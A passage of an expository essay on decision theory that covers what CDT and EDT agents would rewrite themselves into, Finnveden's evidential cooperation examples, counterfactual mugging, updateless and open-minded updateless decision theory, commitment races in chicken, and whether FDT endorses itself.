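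- If F is a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts with no negative coefficients, the agent can treat the other party as running a fixed number of simulations of it. CDT then endorses every best policy.
- If F is continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes, and some of the policies that CDT endorses get closer and closer to the best ones.
- If F is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope everywhere, the agent can hold beliefs about which party it might be that lead CDT to endorse every best policy.
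- If F can jump suddenly, there is a problem in which no reasonable beliefs of this kind lead CDT to endorse the only best policy. To be reasonable, the beliefs must allow that the agent could be any exact copy of itself that might exist, and must give no weight to situations that can't occur.

The results also assume that when a party acts several times, it makes each random choice independently.

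Even where the approach works, CDT may endorse bad policies alongside the best one. In one example, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora must choose twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea can think of Theodora as simulating her three times at each choice and usually following the majority. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which gives her an expected utility of about 2.19. CDT endorses this policy, but it also endorses always defecting, which gives her 2.08, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which gives her 1.68 and is the worst policy she could choose.

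## What an evidential decision theorist would turn itself into

A CDT agent rewrites itself to change what predictors will expect of it. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) has less need to do this, since it already takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It runs into trouble when it learns something, because its choice then stops being evidence about what it has learned. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, an EDT agent won't pay once it is in town, because paying is no longer evidence that it will be rescued, so a driver who can predict this leaves it in the desert. An EDT agent that could rewrite itself before the driver arrived would therefore do so, and son-of-EDT is the procedure it would choose for its successor.

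Finnveden argues that son-of-EDT would act on its parent's correlations rather than its own. It would help agents whose choices were linked to the parent's at the time of the rewrite, even if its own choices were no longer linked to theirs, but it would not help agents whose choices became linked to its own afterwards.

### Leaving predictors out

The argument rests on what Finnveden calls the "no prediction" assumption. Take any two agents, Alice and Bob, and let p be Alice's prior. For every pair of acts X and Y open to Alice, and every observation O that Bob could make,

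p(O | Alice does X) = p(O | Alice does Y)

Bob can't see Alice's act, a forecast of it, or anything else correlated with it, except his own choice and what follows from that choice. Finnveden also assumes that the agents' choices are correlated only because the agents think they may be following similar algorithms. In the wormhole example, these assumptions would keep the part of the correlation that comes from similarity and remove the part that comes from reciprocity.

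The driver in the hitchhiker case is a predictor, so the argument doesn't cover that case, where an EDT agent has a clear reason to rewrite itself. The assumption suits agents who will never observe each other, such as civilizations in distant parts of the universe.

### Alice and Bob choose their successors

Suppose Alice and Bob will each deploy a successor, and the two successors will then play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can deploy either a bot that always defects or an updateless EDT (UEDT) agent, which makes the choice that looks best according to Alice's prior. Bob has the same two options, and Alice thinks he is equally likely to deploy either. She is almost certain that her UEDT agent and his, if both exist, would make the same choice. But she thinks her own choice of successor gives no evidence about which one Bob will deploy or what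 it will do.

If Alice deployed the UEDT agent, it would cooperate. It would value cooperating at −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4, because there is a 50% chance that Bob has deployed a UEDT agent, which would then almost certainly cooperate too. It would value defecting at about $0, because Bob's UEDT agent would then almost certainly defect, and his bot would defect regardless.

Alice makes a different comparison. She expects Bob's UEDT agent, if he deploys one, to cooperate whatever she deploys:

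Deploy the UEDT agent: −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4

Deploy the defector: 0.5 × 10 = $5

Alice deploys the defector and saves the dollar, because her choice of successor isn't strong evidence about what Bob's agent does, even though the UEDT agent's choice would have been.

A fairly weak correlation between Alice's choice and Bob's would change her mind. If her deploying the UEDT agent raised the probability that Bob did the same by d, she would expect to gain an extra 10 × d dollars at a cost of $1, so she would deploy it if d were above 0.1. She would be just as happy with a bot that always cooperated, if choosing it were equally good evidence of cooperation on Bob's side. The bot's own choices would not be correlated with anyone else's, since it would cooperate whatever others did.

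The example assumes that Alice regards Bob's decision as unrelated to hers, which is odd when both face the same question. If Bob reasons as she does, they both deploy defectors and get nothing, whereas two UEDT agents would have earned them $9 each. If Alice expected Bob to reason like her, she would usually see a link well above 0.1 between their decisions. So the example shows what an EDT agent should do when there is no link, but gives no reason to think that this is common.

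Finnveden works out this one case and says only that he suspects the result generalises. There is a good reason to expect that it does. Son-of-CDT follows the policy f that scores best given do(successor follows f). An EDT parent would use an ordinary conditional probability instead:

EU(f) = Σₛ P(s | parent deploys a successor that follows f) · u(f, s)

The formula conditions on the parent's act of deploying the successor. It doesn't include what the successor's later choices would be evidence of from the successor's own point of view. Son-of-EDT is therefore not the UEDT agent in the example, which conditions on its own choice and not on Alice's.

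### What the rewrite makes permanent

If the result does generalise, an EDT agent that rewrites itself fixes at that point whom it will cooperate with later. Suppose Alice rewrites herself in January, when her choices are linked to Bob's with a d of 0.3 and not linked to Dora's at all. Each of them can pay $1 to send one of the others $10. To Alice, a successor that will send money to Bob is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = $2, and one that will send money to Dora is worth −$1. By June the successor may reason exactly as Dora does and quite unlike Bob, but it will still send money to Bob and none to Dora.

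This gives some support to the claim that an agent can't escape its links by building a successor, since the links it had in January still determine whom the successor helps in June. The successor has to keep cooperating, but its choices don't have to stay correlated with those of the agents it helps. The date of the rewrite also matters a good deal, because an agent that rewrites itself while its choices are linked to those of many others will leave a more generous successor than one that waits until it has learned enough to lose most of those links.

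The parent ignores links formed after it chooses a successor only if that choice is no evidence about how the other party will act. If Alice writes her successor in January and someone copies it in June, the copy will contain whatever she wrote, so she has reason to write a successor that cooperates with its copies. The choice can also be evidence about what a predictor does. Suppose Omega scans the agent at either 6am or 8am, and the agent rewrites itself at 7am. Choosing a one-boxing successor is evidence of a full box in both cases, so an EDT agent would write a one-boxer whichever time it was, and average $990,000, while son-of-CDT one-boxes only if the scan is at 8am.

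### A ring of one-way influence

So far Alice and Bob have had the same degree of acausal influence on each other, meaning that each one's choice changed the probability of the other's by the same amount. Finnveden shows how the influence can run mainly one way. Alice, Bob and Carol stand in a circle, facing inwards, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before choosing, each learns whether that person has paid. Alice already knows a lot about what Carol, on her right, has done, so her own choice tells her little more about it. She knows nothing yet about Bob, on her left, so her choice is good evidence about his. (To start things off, one person chosen at random gets a made-up report, so there is a one in three chance that Alice's report tells her nothing about Carol. In a larger circle this would matter less.)

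This circle breaks the "no prediction" assumption, because its members observe one another's choices. Finnveden uses it only to show that such beliefs can be reasonable, and then simply stipulates them for a second case:

- Alice's choice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob's, Bob's has 0.5 on Carol's, and Carol's has 0.5 on Alice's.
- In the other direction, every influence is 0.
- Each of them can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the other two, or pay twice and send to both.

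It might seem that Alice should help Bob, since he is the one she can influence. But if she sends money to Bob, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, the person he can influence, and Alice has lost a dollar. If she sends money to Carol instead, she is helping the person who can influence her. Bob's matching act is to help the person who can influence him, who is Alice. Sending to Carol is therefore worth

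0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

Bob and Carol reason in the same way, and the money goes round the ring in the opposite direction to the influence.

No two of them could have made this deal on their own. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden derives a condition for deals between two parties. Let cₐ be Alice's influence on Bob and c_b be his on her. Alice can give up an amount lₐ to provide Bob with g_b, and Bob can give up k × l_b to provide her with k × gₐ, where he is free to choose the scale k. Alice gains if cₐ × k × gₐ is greater than lₐ, and Bob gains if c_b × g_b is greater than k × l_b. Some k satisfies both conditions exactly when

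cₐ × c_b × (gₐ / l_b) × (g_b / lₐ) > 1

With an influence of 0.5 in both directions and $3 for every $1, the product is 2.25 and a deal is possible. If either influence is 0, the product is 0 whatever the exchange rate. One-way influence can support cooperation only if it eventually returns to its start, as in a ring, or runs along an endless line in which everyone has someone further along to influence.

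### Finding out who has influence

An agent may also be unsure how much influence it has. In the next version of the case, each member of the ring can press any of three buttons, a, b and c, for $0.10 each. Button a reveals whether Alice's influence on Bob is 1 or 0. Buttons b and c do the same for Bob's influence on Carol and Carol's influence on Alice. Everyone initially thinks that each influence is equally likely to be 1 or 0, independently of the others, so each expected influence is 0.5, as before. Each person commits in advance to a policy for which buttons to press and what to do after each result.

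Alice's influence on Bob is her only reason to send money, so it seems sensible for her to check that it exists. Suppose she pays $0.10 to press button a and sends $1 to Carol only if it shows an influence of 1, which happens half the time. If she does influence Bob, though, he follows the matching policy of checking his own influence on Carol and sending money only if he finds some. Alice therefore receives $3 only if both influences are real, which has a probability of a quarter.

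Now suppose Alice presses c instead, and sends money to Carol only if Carol has influence on her. She again pays $0.10 and sends $1 half the time. Bob's matching policy is to check whether Alice has influence on him, and to send the money if she does. If she doesn't, her policy makes no difference to what he does, so she saves on her own payments without losing any of his.

| Alice's policy | Expected cost | Expected receipts due to her influence | Net value |
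|---|---|---|---|
| Always send to Carol | $1.00 | 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send only if she has influence on Bob | $0.10 + 0.5 × $1 = $0.60 | 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Send only if Carol has influence on her | $0.10 + 0.5 × $1 = $0.60 | 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 | $0.90 |

Even if button a were free, the middle policy would be worth only $0.25, half as much as sending money without checking anything. Pressing both a and c and requiring both influences to be real would be worth $0.30.

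The arithmetic is correct given the stipulations. Finnveden speculates that the lesson also applies to much larger and messier cases, so that an EDT agent should investigate who can influence it and should care about its own influence on others only where that bears on some other question. He calls this conclusion "quite wild" and still finds it puzzling. Taken at face value, it seems to imply that an agent should decide how interested to be in such cooperation based on its first impression of its own influence, and never investigate that influence further.

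Finnveden's market analogy makes this less strange. Alice's influence on Bob raises his bargaining power, much as her wanting to buy his goods would. If traders learn who values Alice's goods most, the goods can go to that person, and everyone can share in the gain. If they learn only that one trader's goods are worth more than they thought and another's less, wealth moves from the second trader to the first. Before anyone knows the result, a risk-neutral trader places no value on that prospect, and a risk-averse trader would rather avoid it.

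The conclusion is also much closer to common sense when influence runs equally in both directions. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and they share a button that will show whether their influence on each other is 0.5 or 0.1. Because the influence is equal, learning Alice's influence on Bob also reveals his influence on her. Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 if the influence is 0.5 and 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −$0.70 if it is 0.1. If they think the higher figure is 80% likely, cooperating without checking is worth 0.8 × 0.50 − 0.2 × 0.70 = $0.26. Checking, and cooperating only if the influence is high, is worth 0.8 × 0.50 = $0.40 minus the cost of the button, so each should be willing to pay up to $0.14 to find out.

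Outside these examples, two kinds of discovery could do what the buttons do. Alice might learn how similar Bob's algorithm is to hers. Or she might already know everything about both algorithms but be philosophically unsure how strongly they correlate, and might then learn more by thinking harder. Finnveden expects the second kind of discovery to cause trouble, because the usual rules for updating probabilities don't handle uncertainty about logic or philosophy very well.

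### Which evidence destroys influence

When Alice works out whether Carol can influence her, she must not use her own decision as evidence. Given that she has decided to send the money, the probability that she sends it is 1 whatever Carol does, so her decision screens off Carol's choice, just as Anna's memory of Monday did in the earlier example. If she did use it, Alice would conclude that Carol has no influence on her and that she has no reason to help. If everyone in the ring reasoned like this, nobody would send anything.

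Other evidence is safer. Finnveden proves that, under the "no prediction" assumption, evidence that isn't Alice's own act or an effect of it leaves Carol's influence unchanged on average. Let x and y be Carol's options, let x' be Alice's counterpart to x, and let all the probabilities be Carol's. Her influence on Alice is

d = P(x' | x) − P(x' | y)

Suppose a button will show some result e. Each term of d can be split according to that result:

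P(x' | x) = Σₑ P(e | x) · P(x' | x, e)

P(x' | y) = Σₑ P(e | y) · P(x' | y, e)

The "no prediction" assumption implies that Carol's choice tells her nothing about what Alice will see on the button. P(e | x) and P(e | y) are therefore both equal to P(e). Putting P(e) in their place and subtracting gives

d = Σₑ P(e) · [P(x' | x, e) − P(x' | y, e)]

The expression in brackets is Carol's influence once the result is known, so her original influence is the average of its possible later values. In the ring, button c turns an influence of 0.5 into 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the average is still 0.5.

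The proof fails for Alice's own act because the substitution is no longer allowed. If e is the fact that Alice does x', then P(e | x) and P(e | y) differ by d, so they are equal only if Carol had no influence.

A parent can therefore let its successor learn about the world without expecting this to reduce other agents' influence on it, provided that the successor leaves the parent's decision out of the calculation. But the average uses Carol's probabilities, so an Alice who thought the favourable result less likely than Carol did would expect Carol's influence to shrink. The proof also doesn't show that using the evidence is beneficial. Button a leaves Alice's influence on Bob at 0.5 on average, yet she still loses by making her payments depend on it.

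### An evidential agent that keeps its procedure

If Alice can't rewrite herself or commit to a policy, her current self (Alice-1) leaves the next decision to a later self (Alice-2). Alice-2 has the same values and also follows EDT, but she knows more and acts on her own correlations. Each self has reason to help agents who can influence that self.

Finnveden thinks such an agent will mostly seek evidence that bears on both sets of links. If pressing a button reveals only whether Carol could influence Alice-1, Alice-2 will have no motive to act on the answer, so there is no point in pressing it. If it reveals only whether Carol can influence Alice-2, pressing it may lead Alice-2 to spend money on Carol for reasons Alice-1 doesn't care about. Alice-1 wants to press the button if it answers both questions, or if it links the two Alices to different agents who share the same values.

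An EDT agent may even pay to remain ignorant. In standard decision theory, free evidence is never expected to make a decision worse. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, notes that this can fail for both EDT and CDT if the act of gathering the evidence is itself evidence about the state of the world. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent first pays them $1. An EDT agent that knows the contents takes both boxes, whatever the contents are, because its choice can no longer be evidence about them. The predictor will have foreseen this. If she is right 99% of the time, the agent pays the $1, because it expects $989,999 if it stays ignorant and one-boxes, and only about $11,000 if it finds out.

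Isaacs and Levinstein point out that an evidential decision theorist would prefer to keep the dollar and bind its later self to take one box whatever it saw. If it could rewrite itself, it would do so.

Finnveden also finds reasons to avoid information in cases without a predictor. One is that learning may link Alice-2 to new agents. If reading a stranger's treatise would lead her to reason as the stranger does, Alice-2 would begin to spend money on the stranger's aims, and Alice-1 expects to gain nothing from that. Learning may also break old links. Alice-1's decision to learn is evidence that the agents linked to her will learn too, so she has to expect them to stop cooperating as well.

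Another reason is bargaining position. Suppose either Alice or Bob will end up with power, with an even chance of each, and whoever does can give up 10 units of value to provide the other with 30. Suppose also that they are certain to make the same decision. Before they know who will have the power, a policy of sharing is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 to each of them. If Alice has not yet committed to sharing when she learns that she has the power, she would lose 10 units by sharing and Bob would have nothing to give in return. She should therefore avoid finding out who has the power until she has made the commitment.

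Other decision theories share this problem. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, an earlier essay by Finnveden, claims that no formalised decision theory is immune to harm from information. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, an essay on objections to cooperation based on correlation, tentatively suggests that learning a lot about one's partner hurts this kind of cooperation but helps cooperation based on prediction. The two essays probably don't conflict, because predicting a partner well requires knowing how they decide, whereas the harmful knowledge here is of what they have decided or who holds the stronger position.

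Isaacs and Levinstein think it is more damaging to EDT that an agent may pay to spoil its evidence even when no later decision depends on that evidence. In their main example, kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. They keep him in a cell, where a light flashes once in each of two rounds. Each flash is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and with 10% probability if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is red too. After the first round the kidnappers erase his memory. John is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red, and he is now looking at a red light.

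If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he does, he learns that he is someone who pays on red, so this may be the second round of a sequence that he rigged himself. Either both flashes are red, and the chance of torture is still 90%, or the first was green and the second red, and the chance is 50%. Since he can't rule out the second sequence, his confidence that he will be tortured falls below 90%, and under EDT he should pay for the lower probability. Paying doesn't affect the coin, and under both CDT and functional decision theory he should keep his money. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the calculation depends on a disputed view of how to reason when one doesn't know what time it is, and that on one rival view paying is not good news.

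Paying looks attractive because John's choices in the two rounds are linked, so he can infer from his choice now what he would have done in a round he can't remember. Before the first flash, a plan to pay on red would have given him no evidence about the coin. An EDT agent that could rewrite itself at that point would write a successor that keeps the dollar.

How to write a successor that avoids all these problems is still an open question. Finnveden thinks it should decide whom to help by asking who was linked to its parent, using any evidence except the parent's own act and its effects. He isn't sure of the exact algorithm. He also doesn't know of a neat one that would keep the successor from abandoning a good deal once it learned that it held the stronger position, though he doubts this part is very difficult.

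## Choosing one policy for all times

Learning causes trouble for an evidential agent because it changes which correlations the agent takes into account. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this by keeping to the policy that looked best from its prior. Its time-slices may act quite differently, but they all carry out parts of that one policy, so the correlation between them is built into the theory.

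### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case for UDT is counterfactual mugging, from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a trustworthy predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails.

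Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After the coin has landed tails, paying means losing $100 and refusing costs nothing. A causal decision theory (CDT) agent refuses because paying would have no good effects. An evidential decision theory (EDT) agent refuses because it knows the coin landed tails, so paying can't be good news about the prize. A UDT agent pays.

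Nesov rules out some easier reasons for paying. The agent learns of the game too late to sign a contract that would fine it $1,000 for refusing. Omega will never come back, so the agent can't gain from a reputation for paying. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in almost every branch of a quantum multiverse, so almost no other version of the agent collects the prize.

The predictor needn't be perfect. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent has to estimate Omega's accuracy by examining the program that makes the prediction. With Nesov's payoffs, paying is the better policy if it raises the chance of getting the prize on heads by more than one percentage point.

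One commenter offered a more familiar version. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets remain, one of them the winner. A woman is out when the sellers call, so her friend Bob buys one for her. It loses, and Bob asks her for $100. The ticket was worth $5,000 on average when he bought it, and many people would probably pay him back. This case differs from Omega's because the friendship is itself a reason to pay, and because Bob might have given her the prize even if she was the sort of person who wouldn't have repaid him.

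In a symmetrical version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays either way ends up $9,900 ahead, and an agent that refuses either way gets nothing. This is a good argument for caring about what one would have done in other circumstances. It gives UDT less support than it seems to, because an EDT agent would probably pay too, taking its payment after heads as strong evidence that it would have paid after tails.

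Whether a UDT agent should pay Omega also depends on the probabilities its prior gives to other situations. Suppose a second predictor gives $10,000 to any agent that would refuse Omega. Let p be the prior probability that the agent meets this predictor, and 1 − p the probability that it meets Omega. Paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. A UDT agent still uses this comparison after it sees which predictor it has met, so a mistaken prior can keep costing it money.

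*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) begins with a case in which Omega repeats the mugging but tosses the coin only once. Before the toss, each repetition adds $4,950 to the expected value of a policy of paying. But if the coin landed tails and Omega asks every week, a UDT agent pays $5,200 over a year and never receives anything.

### What an updateless agent does with evidence

An updateless agent still uses evidence, despite its name. *Towards a New Decision Theory* illustrates this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. A policy gives a probability for every possible history of draws. The probability it gives after a red first ball affects the score only in the orderings that begin with a red ball. The second ball is also red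 in four-ninths of those, so the best probability to state is 4/9. An agent that updated on the first ball would give the same answer.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain when the two methods agree. The expected utility of a policy f is a sum over the things the agent might observe:

EU(f) = Σₒ P(o | f) · EU(f, o)

where EU(f, o) is the expected utility of f given observation o. If changing the response to one observation has almost no effect on the other terms or on the probabilities, the agent can choose that response by looking at one term alone, which is what an updating agent does. In counterfactual mugging, the response to tails changes the value of the heads term, so the two methods disagree.

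In another of their examples, Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent first watches some trial tosses. If the coin then lands on the unlucky side, Omega asks for $10. If it lands on the lucky side, Omega pays $100 to an agent that it predicts would have paid the $10.

The agent should take the trial tosses into account only if Omega's prediction depends on them. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should pay when the probability of the unlucky side is below 10/11. After eight trial tosses that all come up unlucky, that probability is 9/10, so the agent should pay. After ten, it is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. Now suppose Omega instead makes the chance of the prize equal to the overall probability that the agent pays, counting every set of trial tosses it might have seen. A policy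 of paying after a set of tosses with prior probability P adds $50 × P to the expected prize and costs at most $10 × P, so the agent should pay whatever tosses it sees.

### Facts the agent could work out

Omega could replace the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is odd. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit may think odd and even equally likely, in which case paying is still worth $4,950. But being updateless about such a fact is harder, because an agent can leave an observation out of its calculations, whereas it may work out the digit while looking for the best policy.

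One solution is to limit how much computing the agent does before it chooses a policy. Whatever it can work out within the limit becomes part of its prior, and it treats the results of longer computations as observations. For example, its policy might be to pay if the digit turns out to be odd and Omega asks for money. A single program could carry out this policy by computing the digit and then acting accordingly, so choosing a policy amounts to a very limited agent choosing which program to run when it has more computing power.

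Any agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself is in this position. Suppose it has one second to think tonight and a year of computing time starting tomorrow. Tonight it decides how its later self will act on the results of that computing. The later self follows those instructions whatever the results are, so it is updateless about everything the agent couldn't compute tonight. The later self is also the successor the agent chose, so on this argument "son-of-X" and "the logically updateless version of X" describe the same agent, at least when computing power grows over time.

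The argument seems right about facts the agent hasn't worked out when it rewrites itself. But if it already knows that the digit is the losing one, it will write a successor that refuses to pay. The argument also doesn't specify which decision theory the limited agent follows, and this affects the result. For example, a CDT agent that rewrites itself tonight will still ignore its correlation with a prediction made this morning, but an EDT agent won't.

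The proposer of this argument finds "son-of-X" unsatisfying as a theory because it is hard to know what this successor to X would do, and the reasons for liking X may not apply to the successor. A commenter replied that anyone who trusts X's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself.

Wei Dai, who had proposed something similar in 2011, asked how long the limited agent should think before it fixes its policy. If it thinks too briefly, its probabilities may be badly wrong. Demski and colleagues likewise describe the prior of such an agent as terrible, because the agent hasn't had time to make its beliefs coherent. In the digit version of counterfactual mugging, the agent should pay unless it is more than about 99% sure that the digit is the losing one. After a second's thought it might be 99.5% sure for no good reason, and turn down a bet that should have looked very good.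 If it thinks for too long, it will work out the digit and may refuse to pay because of what it found.

Dai also worried about cases with several agents. If the builders of rival AI systems expect them to bargain with one another, each builder has a reason to give its system less thinking time than would otherwise be best. A system that fixes its policy early may force the others to adapt to it, and it avoids adapting to commitments they have already made. The reply was that one could treat thinking time as an adjustable setting and try to prove that the policy does well if the setting is high enough and the problems come late enough. This would help analyse the problem but wouldn't solve it.

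### The race to commit

The game of chicken shows how such a race could end badly. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. A driver who dares while the other swerves gets 0, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both dare, they crash and get −10 each.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider a version in which Alice's opponent moves first, after perfectly predicting how she will respond. If she decides in the moment, she swerves when he dares, because swerving gets her −1 and crashing gets her −10. He foresees this and dares, so she gets −1. An updateless Alice compares policies instead. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he foresees that daring would cause a crash, so he swerves and she gets 0.

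But her opponent may also have a fixed policy. Let q be the probability that he dares regardless of Alice's policy. Always daring is then worth −10q to her, and the policy of swerving when he dares is worth −1, so she should always dare if q is below 1/10. Macé and colleagues call such an opponent crazy, but an updateless agent who committed to daring before it thought about Alice would behave the same way.

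Suppose two updateless drivers each put q at 5%. Each expects −0.5 from committing to dare and −1 from staying flexible, so both commit, and both get −10. Neither miscalculated, but if either had thought for longer, it might have realised that the other faced the same choice and that q was much higher than 5%.

Thinking for longer is also risky. If Alice works out that her opponent will probably dare, she has a reason to swerve, and an opponent who can predict this has a reason to dare. She can learn a good deal about what he will do by considering his incentives, without observing him. She may therefore judge it safer to commit before thinking about him much, and he may judge the same about her.

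One proposed remedy is a compulsory waiting period. Commitments would become binding only after a fixed delay, and each party could then confirm or withdraw its own based on what the others had done. The proposal includes the caveat that this could start new races. It would also need a way to make everyone wait.

Some defenders of UDT say that an updateless agent doesn't need to rush to make commitments. It can wait until a problem arises, work out what it would have committed to, and do that. Critics answer that the result depends on what the agent imagines its earlier self knew. If the imagined self knows that people often make threats and carry them out, it may decide to give in to threats, and others will then threaten the agent. If the imagined self knows too little, it may make rash commitments that the agent would be bound to follow.

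### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent may also commit badly because some possibility has never occurred to it. Macé and colleagues distinguish two ways of responding when the agent later thinks of that possibility. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps its policy. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have started with if it had thought of the possibility, and switches to the policy that is best under that prior.

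Suppose Alice has never considered that an opponent might be crazy. Her policy is to dare whatever happens, and she expects any opponent to swerve. Then one dares, and the possibility occurs to her. If she decides that her prior should have given it a probability of ½, always daring was worth −5 and swerving when he dares was worth −1, so she swerves. If she decides on 5%, always daring was worth −0.5, and she dares just as a closed-minded agent would. His daring only brings the possibility to her attention, whereas an updating agent would also treat it as evidence that he is crazy.

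An ordinary opponent can exploit this. If he foresees that she will think of crazy opponents and swerve, he will dare to make her think of them. She then gets −1. A closed-minded Alice would have got 0 against him, but she would crash into opponents who really are crazy. Macé and colleagues find that, in general, no agent can both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from such exploitation. They think following the best policy matters more. If the revised prior gives even odds, insisting on safety means always daring, which lowers Alice's average payoff by four units.

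Their proposal doesn't say how to choose the revised prior. One suggested rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same, but critics object that a new possibility can also affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. The proposal may not prevent races either. According to Macé and colleagues, an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only if at least one of these conditions held:

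- Staying open-minded takes more computing.
- The agent fears it will come to hold beliefs or preferences that it now rejects.
- Others treat open-minded and closed-minded agents differently, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment.

In a commitment race, others are likely to treat open-minded and closed-minded agents differently, because they gain nothing by trying to change a closed-minded agent's mind. An open-minded agent that foresaw a race could therefore have a reason to make itself closed-minded before the race began.

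### The trade-off between learning and commitment

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that no degree of updatelessness avoids a basic trade-off. An agent that acts on what it learns can respond well to its circumstances, but others can exploit how it responds. Ignoring what it learns prevents this, but the agent may then act on a foolish prior.

Yudkowsky replied that this misdescribes updatelessness. An updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to information as its past self would have wanted. Learning something therefore can't put it in conflict with its past self or its counterfactual selves. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn freely, but argued that the prior has to determine how their acts will depend on what they learn, and that different priors will determine this differently. Two agents could each follow UDT perfectly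 and still crash, like the drivers who each put q at 5%.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can manipulate it. Otherwise, the agent has committed in advance to ignoring some facts.

Greater intelligence may not help either. A cleverer agent is better at finding ways to cooperate, but also at finding ways to get more for itself, and its rivals may be just as clever. Soto compares this to playing the board game Go against a copy of oneself, where winning doesn't get easier as one improves.

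One commenter proposed a compromise in which the agent updates on the results of its own computations but not on its observations. This agent would still pay in the coin version of counterfactual mugging, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would refuse to pay in the digit version once it knew the digit was the losing one, but the commenter expected such cases to be rare. Soto doubted there is a sharp line between computing and observing. He also thought other agents might still gain by committing before they had worked things out.

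Another critic argued that Alice should sometimes dare even after she learns that her opponent has committed to daring. Suppose the two could have agreed to let a coin toss decide who swerves, for an expected payoff of −0.5 each. If Alice always swerves, her opponent gets 0 and benefits from having committed. If she dares with a probability of just over 5%, he expects slightly less than −0.5 and would have done better to agree to the coin toss. Daring this often lowers her own expected payoff from −1 to about −1.45. Soto replied that whether this strategy works depends on what the opponent believes. The opponent may have a different idea of what is fair, and may have committed to punishing anyone who doesn't share it.

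Soto's case seems to be a strong argument that no rule is safe for every possible prior. It doesn't show that the trade-off will usually cause significant losses, and he says that almost all deliberation is probably safe.

### When an agent has no reason to rewrite itself

An agent that already behaves as it would have committed to behaving should have little reason to rewrite itself. A dynamically consistent agent may still have reason to. Sylvester Kollin pointed out in a comment on Soto's essay that philosophers count "sophisticated" agents as dynamically consistent. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and plans around it, so it never makes a plan it won't carry out. In counterfactual mugging, it foresees that it would refuse to pay, so it never plans to pay. Wei Dai replied that such an agent would still rewrite itself before the coin toss if it could, because an agent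 that pays has better prospects. He called the property it lacks "self-endorsement". Kollin noted that philosophers call a similar property "self-recommendation", which a theory has if it counts itself among the theories one may use.

Functional decision theory (FDT) was partly meant to have this property, but *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a game in which one version of it doesn't. Someone copies a deterministic agent and randomly makes one of the two a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns its own role, and they then choose without communicating. The first number in each cell is the inmate's payoff and the second is the guard's:

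| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the main formulation of FDT, an agent supposes that its decision function gives a certain output for the observations it has. The guard therefore considers the output for "I am the guard", and the inmate considers the output for "I am the inmate". The inputs differ and neither output determines the other, so each player treats the other's choice as fixed and defects. The inmate gets −1 and the guard gets 0.

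Before the roles are assigned, the agent is equally likely to get either one. Defecting in both roles yields −0.5 on average, and cooperating in both yields 3.5. An agent that knew it was about to play would therefore rewrite itself to cooperate in both roles rather than remain an FDT agent of this kind.

FDT supposes a change in the output itself, which cuts the arrows leading into it. Even if both outputs come from a shared computation further back, the change therefore can't reach the other output through that computation. The agent could solve the problem by choosing a whole policy instead, as it could in Wei Dai's case of the numbered copies. The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer already does this, and the essay now carries a correction. The objection therefore counts against choosing one act at a time but not against FDT in general.

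### Trusting a later self

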